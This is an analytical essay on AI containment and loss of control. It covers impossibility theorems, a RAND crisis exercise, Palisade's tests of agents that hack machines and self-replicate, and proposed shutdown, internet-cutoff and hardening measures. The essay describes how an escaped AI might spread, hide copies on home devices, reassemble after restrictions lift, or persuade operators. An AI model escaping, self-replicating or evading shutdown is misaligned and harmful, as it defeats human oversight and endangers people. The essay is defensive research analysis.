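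Strictly, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle one could wait to see which happens. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so the limit on memory makes no practical difference.

A more important limit comes from how they define containment. Their control strategy has to stop an AI when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that approves only the programs it has proved safe and blocks all the others, including many harmless ones, although a checker that blocked too much would make the AI useless.

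Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle in the first version of their paper. By 2021 they had changed this to "total containment" and added that, at best, approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. An error rate of one in a billion would fall short of a proof of safety, but it would be far better than anything people can now promise about AI.

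### Checking one program instead of all programs

The theorem does not rule out checking the particular program people intend to run, and they do not need a method that works for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any method for solving the halting problem must fail in infinitely many cases, but may still give correct answers in others.

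People can still make progress on a problem that no general method can solve. One example, which Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss, is the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. In 2021 the case of programs with five internal states was still unsettled, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of them. An online collaboration settled it in 2024, partly by working through the hardest programs one at a time. But larger programs require increasingly complex methods, without limit, and an AI is enormously larger than these programs.

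Some properties are also much easier to check than others. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the pessimistic results using Rice's theorem, under which no method can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's description, and an engineer can check some of these, such as whether the program has at most 100 states or whether its text contains an instruction to open a network connection. But the size and layout of a large neural network reveal little about what it will do.

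Developers might avoid this difficulty by building the AI so that they can prove it safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers could construct a family of provably aligned AIs from a finite set of provably aligned operations. These AIs would also have to finish every task in a finite number of steps. Someone would still have to define acceptable behaviour, since the proof could show only that the AI met that definition.

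Yampolskiy accepts that people could in theory design a particular AI to be safe, but doubts that they will. He notes that a leading AI conference may attract 10,000 people, while its safety workshop attracts about 100. He estimates that even if each safety researcher is ten times as productive as other researchers, there is at most about a 9% chance that the first general AI will have been designed for safety from the start. In the other 91% of cases, he says, people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

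This reply uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In the theorem, it means that a single method has to work for every possible program. An AI from a careless company is one particular program, and nothing in the theorem prevents people from analysing it. Conference attendance figures are also a poor guide to how a company with its own safety staff will build its systems. A better basis for his practical worry is that developers train today's models instead of writing them line by line, and do not understand much of what the training produces.

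### From no guarantee to no recovery

Taken together, the proofs support the first of these conclusions, but not the other two:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will never do harm.
2. People will in fact lose control of it.
3. Once people have lost control, they will never regain it.

In the abstract of his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Scientific American credited the paper with a stronger claim, that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem.

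People will lose control only if somebody builds and runs a superintelligence, it acts against their wishes, and their safeguards fail. Yampolskiy supports his prediction that the safeguards will fail by comparing safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that developers would have to create the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs for a hundred years or more. He has also written that every security system eventually fails, and that if yours has not, "just wait longer". No evidence could refute that claim, because a safeguard that had worked for a century could still fail later.

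Whether failure is inevitable depends on how the risk changes over time. If people had a 1% chance of losing control every year, the chance would reach 63% over a century. If the yearly chance started at 1% but halved each year, the total would stay below 2% over any length of time. Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow, because the AI would keep improving itself and leave its controllers further behind. He told the podcast that people could keep up "for a while", but not indefinitely. He may be right, but this is a forecast that AI will improve faster than people's defences, and the impossibility theorems do not settle it.

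For people to lose control permanently, the AI would also have to anticipate every countermeasure that could defeat it, and a single human failure would have to be irreversible.

The impossibility results cast doubt on perfect anticipation, because they limit AIs as well as people. No superintelligence could decide for every program whether it would do harm, and that includes programs people might write to attack it. Yampolskiy also cites Foster and Young's game-theory proof that in some strategic situations even perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from past actions alone. He uses this to argue that machines would struggle to anticipate what people want, but they might also struggle to anticipate how people would try to stop them.

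A superintelligence might still predict people far better than they could predict it, and defeat nearly all their efforts to regain control. But on the podcast Yampolskiy stressed that defenders have to protect everything, while attackers need to find only one weakness. After a takeover, the AI would be the defender, if it had left people alive and able to look for a weakness.

Yampolskiy argues that failure would be final by contrasting it with ordinary cybersecurity, where someone whose account is hacked can get a new password and a new credit card. Nobody gets a second chance after extinction, but this does not show that every loss of control would kill everyone, or even give the AI lasting power. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents and later shut them down. Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity above 99%, but he cannot derive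 such a figure from the theorems, because it depends on how likely people are to build a superintelligence and whether they could recover after first losing control of it.

### The stages he leaves open

Yampolskiy limits the 2020 paper to what he considers the likely worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, which repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He chose this case because anyone who could control it could also control easier ones. But even if people could not control it, they might still be able to control easier cases.

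Yampolskiy's example at the easy end is a program that plays noughts and crosses. People can check its source code, and he calls it fully controllable, explainable and safe. He leaves the cases in between to future work, and asks researchers to establish clear boundaries between systems that people can and can't control. The cases in between include a large population of human-level AIs, an AI that is superhuman only at hacking and persuasion, and an AI that still needs people to run its power stations. His argument does not settle whether people could regain control from any of these.

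Yampolskiy grants that people may get several attempts at the easier problems, but only one at the hardest. His comments on the podcast suggest this is because the damage from a failure is proportional to what the system can do, so people can usually survive the failures of weaker systems. They could then use what they learned to improve the next safeguard, or decide against building anything stronger.

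Yampolskiy has since become less confident that people will have time to do this. He told The Great Simplification that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a system may now be dangerous during the test. In his view, confining an AI only "buys you time". To learn from the AI, people have to look at what it produces, and it can use that contact to manipulate them or look for flaws in its confinement.

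Yampolskiy thinks the Hugging Face breach confirms the prediction in his 2012 paper that AI would escape from confinement. The breach is good evidence that tests can fail to confine AI agents, but not that escape is irreversible. OpenAI's slow response supports his concern about incidents that nobody has discovered yet. The breach also gave people one of those extra chances to learn, although Yampolskiy complained that he would have expected such an incident to scare developers away from building something even more capable.

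### Why partial control does not satisfy him

Yampolskiy writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where extinction is possible. The harm an AI can do grows with its abilities, so a fault that only embarrasses a company today could kill everyone if a superintelligence had it. People could not learn from such a mistake and would have to avoid it for as long as the AI existed. He also thinks every patch adds new weaknesses, so developers would never finish repairing the system.

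The obvious objection is that reducing a risk is worthwhile even if nobody can eliminate it, especially when the stakes are high. In a world of eight billion people, a safeguard that cut the chance of human extinction from 10% to 1% would save 720 million lives on average.

Yampolskiy's answer is persuasive when people are deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because a 1% chance of killing everyone would be an extraordinary risk to take voluntarily. But if somebody is going to build it anyway, reducing the risk from 10% to 1% is very valuable. He accepts this at the end of his paper, where he writes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is "a lot better than doing nothing".

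### Refusing to run what nobody can verify

If nobody can verify that a superintelligence is safe, people can avoid losing control of one by not running it, even if all of Yampolskiy's proofs are correct. He agrees and recommends this policy. He said on The Great Simplification that he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence instead of a pause, and added that "not doing things is very easy".

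Stopping development may be very hard in practice. Yampolskiy recognises that a company that stops alone expects others to replace it, so he wants the United States and China to press all the leading developers to stop together. They would also have to stop before the dangerous tests began, so people would have to recognise a system as too capable while they were still building it. Alfonseca and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to do this reliably, because deciding whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent is as hard as deciding whether it is harmful. A ban could avoid that problem by limiting something easier to measure, such as the computing power used for training, but it might then forbid some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

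Researchers also disagree about how much people would give up. Engineers already prove that some restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling programs, work correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues think software restricted in this way could not help with the hardest problems, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. Yampolskiy, by contrast, expects narrow AI tools, each of which may be superhuman at its own job, to provide all the economic benefits and cure specific diseases.

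In 2020 he suggested combining many such tools, each easier for people to control than one all-powerful system. He acknowledged that the combined tools might act like a general AI. Developers would then have to verify the whole collection, because checking each tool separately could miss what they do together.

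## How people could stop an AI already outside their control

If people run an AI that they could not verify, and it escapes and begins to act against them, they have to detect that something is wrong, verify that an AI is responsible, contain it, neutralise it and recover from the damage. Containment stops the AI from spreading and acting. Neutralisation removes the threat so that it does not return when people lift containment. Gruetzemacher takes this order from the usual way of handling computer break-ins. His framework leaves out detection and verification, although the other steps depend on them.

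### Noticing the AI and confirming what it is

The company that built the AI is most likely to notice the problem first, because it can see what its own machines are doing. Gruetzemacher argues that, without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile AI while the response still involves at most one data centre. He wants them to prepare automatic cut-offs and rules for reporting worrying behaviour. OpenAI's slow response in July 2026 shows that a developer can miss this early opportunity.

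Once the AI is on other people's computers, someone has to tell its attacks apart from those of ordinary criminals. Suppose one large cyberattack in 1,000 is the work of an uncontrolled AI, and an alarm catches 99% of those but also goes off for 1% of the others. In 100,000 attacks, it would catch 99 by AIs and raise 999 false alarms, so an alarm would be right only about 9% of the time. That may be enough to justify disconnecting a few servers, but a government would want far better evidence before it cut off a country's electricity.

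### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Uncertainty about the attacker also dominated an exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a role-playing scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players acted as the president's national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts.

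The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

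The best response depended on who had attacked. Players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was an AI, and they could hardly do both. Some steps made sense in either case, such as protecting essential services and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

After the players learned that AI agents were responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups could not agree on what the public should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed. Players also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines quickly, because private companies run them and many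 come from abroad. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would use to coordinate.

An exercise like this can show what experienced people find they lack in a crisis. All four groups, for example, wanted a way to work with China against an uncontrolled AI, which they would have had to set up beforehand. But the exercise cannot show how likely such a crisis is or whether a plan would work, because the designers wrote the AI's moves in advance. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but in the script, the AI had already spread across the world. The groups also differed a great deal. One consisted entirely of current and former government people, while nine of the twelve players in another were junior analysts.

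### How far an AI could copy itself

Whether an AI could spread like the one in the exercise depends partly on its ability to copy itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) rated the evidence for this ability "Speculative" because the two studies it examined had conflicting results. But the paper covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and the evidence has since become much stronger.

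Older tests of self-replication mostly measured parts of the task. AISI's RepliBench, for instance, tests the necessary skills separately. A model probably needs all of them to replicate, but it could have them all and still fail to combine them.

Palisade Research tested the whole process of self-replication in May 2026. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents break into another computer, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy running. The table leaves out runs in which a model refused to take part.

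| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These models installed a version of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download, rather than copies of themselves, because their own files stay on their developers' servers. Qwen models could copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 33% of runs. In another test, an agent running on that model received a single instruction and, without further help, spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's warning that borders would greatly complicate a shutdown,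 since each copy would fall under a different country's laws.

These were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no further defences and a chip powerful enough to run the model, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Outside such tests, an AI would soon run out of machines that were both powerful enough and badly protected, so it could not keep spreading at the four-country test's rate of one new copy every 54 minutes. If every copy kept up that rate, one would become about 120 million in a day.

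People could stop an AI from spreading even with imperfect defences, as long as they removed its copies quickly enough. Suppose each attempt to copy itself has a one-in-three chance of success. If people remove each copy after two attempts, it makes 0.67 new copies on average, and the AI eventually dies out. If each copy manages six attempts, it makes two new copies on average, and the AI keeps spreading.

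According to Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks people will soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI that could copy itself to thousands of computers. The tests do not establish that, because nobody was trying to stop the copies. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about a rogue AI. But the two dangers overlap, because criminals could lose control of an agent they had released.

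Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

### Cutting off what the AI needs

To contain an AI that has spread, people can attack what it needs instead of looking for every copy. Gruetzemacher lists five such needs: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. They are ordered roughly by how much shutting them down would harm people, from least to most, with power last. An AI needs all five to operate worldwide, though it might survive in one region with fewer. Containment can succeed even if copies remain, provided they can no longer do much.

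He sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating chosen systems, closing at most one data centre | Disruption for one company and its customers |
| 1 | Closing many data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic, with billions losing food, water or medical care |

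In his view, people should use a measure only when the AI threatens at least about as much harm as the measure would cause. They should also keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that it worked, because a hostile AI will adapt. But if the loss of control is accidental, with automated systems driving one another out of control, briefly disconnecting them may be enough, as when a stock exchange halts trading during a crash. People can install such automatic circuit breakers now, and Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect the system by default if they fail.

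Which class of methods people need to stop an AI depends on more than its intelligence. A very capable AI that has just escaped may still depend on a few computers that people can identify, and Gruetzemacher thinks there may be a short period when they can stop it with fairly little effort. A swarm of much less capable AIs may be harder to remove if it has already spread across cloud services and home devices.

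### Three measures with worldwide reach

In the worst case, people would need to act everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading worldwide, is about to cause a catastrophe, and can survive without human maintenance.

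#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space could destroy the computers and power equipment that an AI relies on. It would send a pulse of energy to the ground, creating high voltages in wires. But buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless metal one cuts its strength about tenfold, so many data centres might keep working. The power grid is more vulnerable because its long cables pick up more of the energy, but people need the grid too.

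Vermeer estimates that a strong electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear warhead would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 warheads. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Nobody could know how well the pulses would work before using them, and an AI with protected robots and backups might recover before people did. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

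#### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. No single switch can do this, but Vermeer considers three approaches.

The companies that run the main long-distance networks could stop sharing the routes other networks use to reach theirs, so most data would no longer reach its destination. Many of these companies are outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together.

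Governments could also shut down the directory that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. This might be easier to arrange, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep temporary copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An agent spreading as fast as Palisade's could make about 27 hops in that time, and an AI could bypass the directory by using the numerical addresses directly.

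The third approach is to physically disconnect the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchanges where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Shutting down the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would still carry some.

Any of these would also disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, and the systems that run power and water plants. They would leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to search for the copies without the internet.

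#### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers the rogue AI was using and use up the computing power it needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Either would do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, although vermin would slow down the computers people were using.

The vermin and the hunter might both miss machines that the rogue AI had secured against them. The vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. People could give the vermin an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. The main difficulty with the hunter is control. If people restrict it tightly, it may lose to an opponent that has no restrictions, but otherwise it may become a second AI they can't control. The hunter would have one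 large advantage, since people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has built it for this purpose. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would reserve specialised AI for neutralisation, because it can't cut off an AI's power or connections as quickly as direct shutdowns.

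None of the three measures looks reliable. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to specific data centres, which he thinks would often be better when people know where the AI is. Governments that planned together beforehand could take such measures in many countries at once. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to one country acting alone against an AI that no longer needs people, and much less to an AI that still relies on human technicians.

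### Making sure the AI does not come back

Containment stops an AI by cutting off its electricity or connections, but the AI's files may survive. If people restore the power before removing those files, copies of the AI start up again with the computers, and the danger returns to almost its former level.

A hostile AI could prepare to wait out the restrictions people use to stop it. In Gruetzemacher's example, it splits its files among many home devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and reassembles the AI when it finds reports that people are relaxing the restrictions. The AI might run very slowly at first, but it would have learned from its failed attempt.

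An AI could recover from even a few missed copies. Suppose 10,000 machines hold a copy and inspectors find 99.9% of them, leaving about ten. If every copy made another every 54 minutes, there would be 10,000 again in about nine hours. To have a 99% chance of finding all 10,000, inspectors could miss only about one copy in a million on average.

A second outbreak would probably be slower, because people would have repaired the flaws the AI used the first time and would be watching for it. If the AI were fairly weak, people might accept occasional outbreaks, as they already do with computer viruses. They could not accept them if one more might be enough for the AI to take over.

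Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them. The surest method is to replace the computers and network equipment, or to leave some restrictions in place permanently. He doubts that people would do this unless the disaster had already been enormous. The AI would probably stay silent, so each month without trouble would make reconnecting everything more tempting.

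### The cost of an emergency shutdown

People would have to survive containment until the AI was neutralised. Gruetzemacher warns that a few days without digital systems could break supply chains across a region or the world. A long power cut would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment. Leaders might therefore hesitate to order a shutdown even when they needed one.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI will take over unless people stop it, *q* the chance that a shutdown would stop it, *L* the number of people a takeover would kill, and *C* the number a shutdown would kill. A shutdown saves lives on average when

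*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 4 billion, *C* is 100 million and *q* is 0.5, leaders should order the shutdown when *p* is above 5%. An alarm that was right 9% of the time would pass this test if every AI it detected would otherwise take over. But about nine in ten shutdowns would kill 100 million people when there was no takeover to prevent. Closing data centres or cutting some networks first could give investigators time to check the alarm, if the AI acted slowly enough.

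If stockpiling food, water and medicine in advance reduced *C* to 10 million, a shutdown would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above 0.5%. Researchers, including Turchin's co-author Denkenberger, have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their findings. He adds that such preparations could deter an AI by making leaders more likely to order a shutdown. But an AI that expected people to replace it soon might still take the risk.

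Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether people could still change course afterwards, and would consider it inadequate if it left power concentrated in a few hands. Whoever can cut off a nation's electricity in an emergency could misuse that authority, and players in the RAND exercise raised similar concerns about security and civil rights.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

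An AI far more intelligent than people might foresee all these measures and prevent them. Research at RAND offers some hope even then. Geist and Moon look for things that no intelligence could do, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose basing defences on such limits, and Gruetzemacher builds on both pieces of work. People would not have to outsmart the AI if their defence depended on mathematics or physics.

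Some of the limits come from computational complexity, which is how much computation a problem requires. A common type of encryption uses a key with about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. A cleverer AI might find a shortcut, because nobody has proved that none exists, but researchers have searched for decades without finding a practical one.

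Information theory, the mathematics of communication, provides a stronger guarantee. If people scramble a message with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, the result reveals only the message's length. It is equally consistent with every message of that length, so even a perfect reasoner could not tell which was the real one.

The AI would need a robot or a person at the site to reconnect a cable, or to restart a generator after someone had closed its fuel valve by hand.

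The physical shutdown controls Gruetzemacher wants for the energy system rely on such limits. He suggests that restarting a power station could require two people to be there in person, and that robots could contain hardware that stops them unless people regularly send an encrypted authorisation.

#### Whether such defences would hold

Human attackers have already beaten physical isolation. In about 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. The plant was still vulnerable because people and equipment moved in and out. Attackers often get past encryption in a similar way, by stealing the key or finding a mistake in the software.

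The best reply is that the defences need not be perfect. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to close the reliable routes, leaving an AI with ones that may fail or expose it, such as persuading people. Suppose it has a 10% chance of secretly winning over any one operator. If a restart requires two operators and their decisions are independent, its chance of secretly winning over both is 1%, and each operator it approaches may report it.

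Persuasion is a more serious problem when the AI only needs people to do nothing. A shutdown control is useless if the operators believe the alarm is false, or if the AI threatens to cut off a hospital. The authorisation system for robots has an advantage because the robots stop unless people act, so the AI would need repeated authorisations to keep them running. But companies lose money when robots stop, so they would be tempted to make the authorisations last for years or have software renew them automatically.

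Hardening also takes a long time. In a small 2022 survey that Vermeer cites, only 15% of participants in a routing-security programme had reviewed or tested a more secure version of the system that directs internet traffic. Robots that people have already bought would need new hardware, and a country that refused to install it could leave everyone exposed. Supporters of hardening can answer that partial progress still helps, especially against the first dangerous AIs. Gruetzemacher points out that people can begin now, without first agreeing to pause AI development or working out how to align it. But he insists that they design the defences to withstand an AI, since protection against human attackers may not be enough.

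*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a forum essay, gives another reason to try to stop a superintelligence from doing harm. Doing so would also protect people from a company or government that used an obedient one to seize power, and it would make freely downloadable AI much less dangerous.

Defences based on physical limits could let people regain control in some cases where they otherwise couldn't. But people would have to install them before the crisis, and they would do little against an AI that had already built its own power stations and robots without such defences.

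### One escape at two levels of ability

This scenario compares two AIs that differ only in how fast they copy themselves, where they can run, and whether they need people. Each starts with ten copies outside its developer's control. People notice something wrong on day 7, confirm the cause on day 14, and begin containment on day 21.

| | Less able AI | More able AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Doubles every four days | Doubles every day |
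| Spread | Runs only in data centres | Also hides on home computers and phones |
| Self-sufficiency | Needs people for power and repairs | Controls remote sites where robots produce chips, robots and electricity |

By day 21 the less able AI has about 380 copies in a few dozen data centres. Governments cut the power there, and engineers replace the storage drives. Many businesses lose their records and some never reopen. The AI may return once or twice from a backup that someone missed. Recovery is expensive, but homes still have electricity and the AI cannot restore power to the data centres.

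If the AI copied itself faster but nothing else changed, it could have 21 million copies by day 21, provided it found enough hardware. By Epoch AI's latest estimate, that would take between an eighth and nearly two thirds of the world's capacity for running leading models, so the hardware's owners would probably notice before it got that far. People might have to close almost every large data centre on Earth, which would do enormous economic damage but would still contain the AI.

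If the fast AI can also hide on home devices, closing the data centres is not enough. People could turn off the electricity everywhere, but they need water within days, and a copy of the AI can remain intact on a dead phone for ten years. They would have to restore essential services on new, separate equipment and keep billions of old devices switched off until someone had checked or destroyed them. People would still be in charge, though they might have far less computing for a generation.

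Whether people can stop the AI depends most on whether it is self-sufficient. If it has its own power, factories and robots, shutting down the public grid weakens people and leaves the AI running. People may be able to bomb a single site if they know where it is, but they have no means left of regaining control if the AI has many sites and can hide or defend them.

People can regain control as long as they can deprive the AI of something it needs more urgently than they do. Great intelligence could help an AI escape this dependence, but human decisions could also remove it. A superintelligence that had just escaped into one data centre might still need the public grid, while a human-level AI might not if companies had already put it in charge of fully automated factories and power stations.

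Responding earlier would help in some of these cases. If containment began on day 10, the fast AI would have about 10,000 copies instead of 21 million. Starting eleven days earlier would make little difference if the AI already controlled several self-sufficient sites. To prevent the AI from taking those sites, people would have had to keep control of them from the time they built them.
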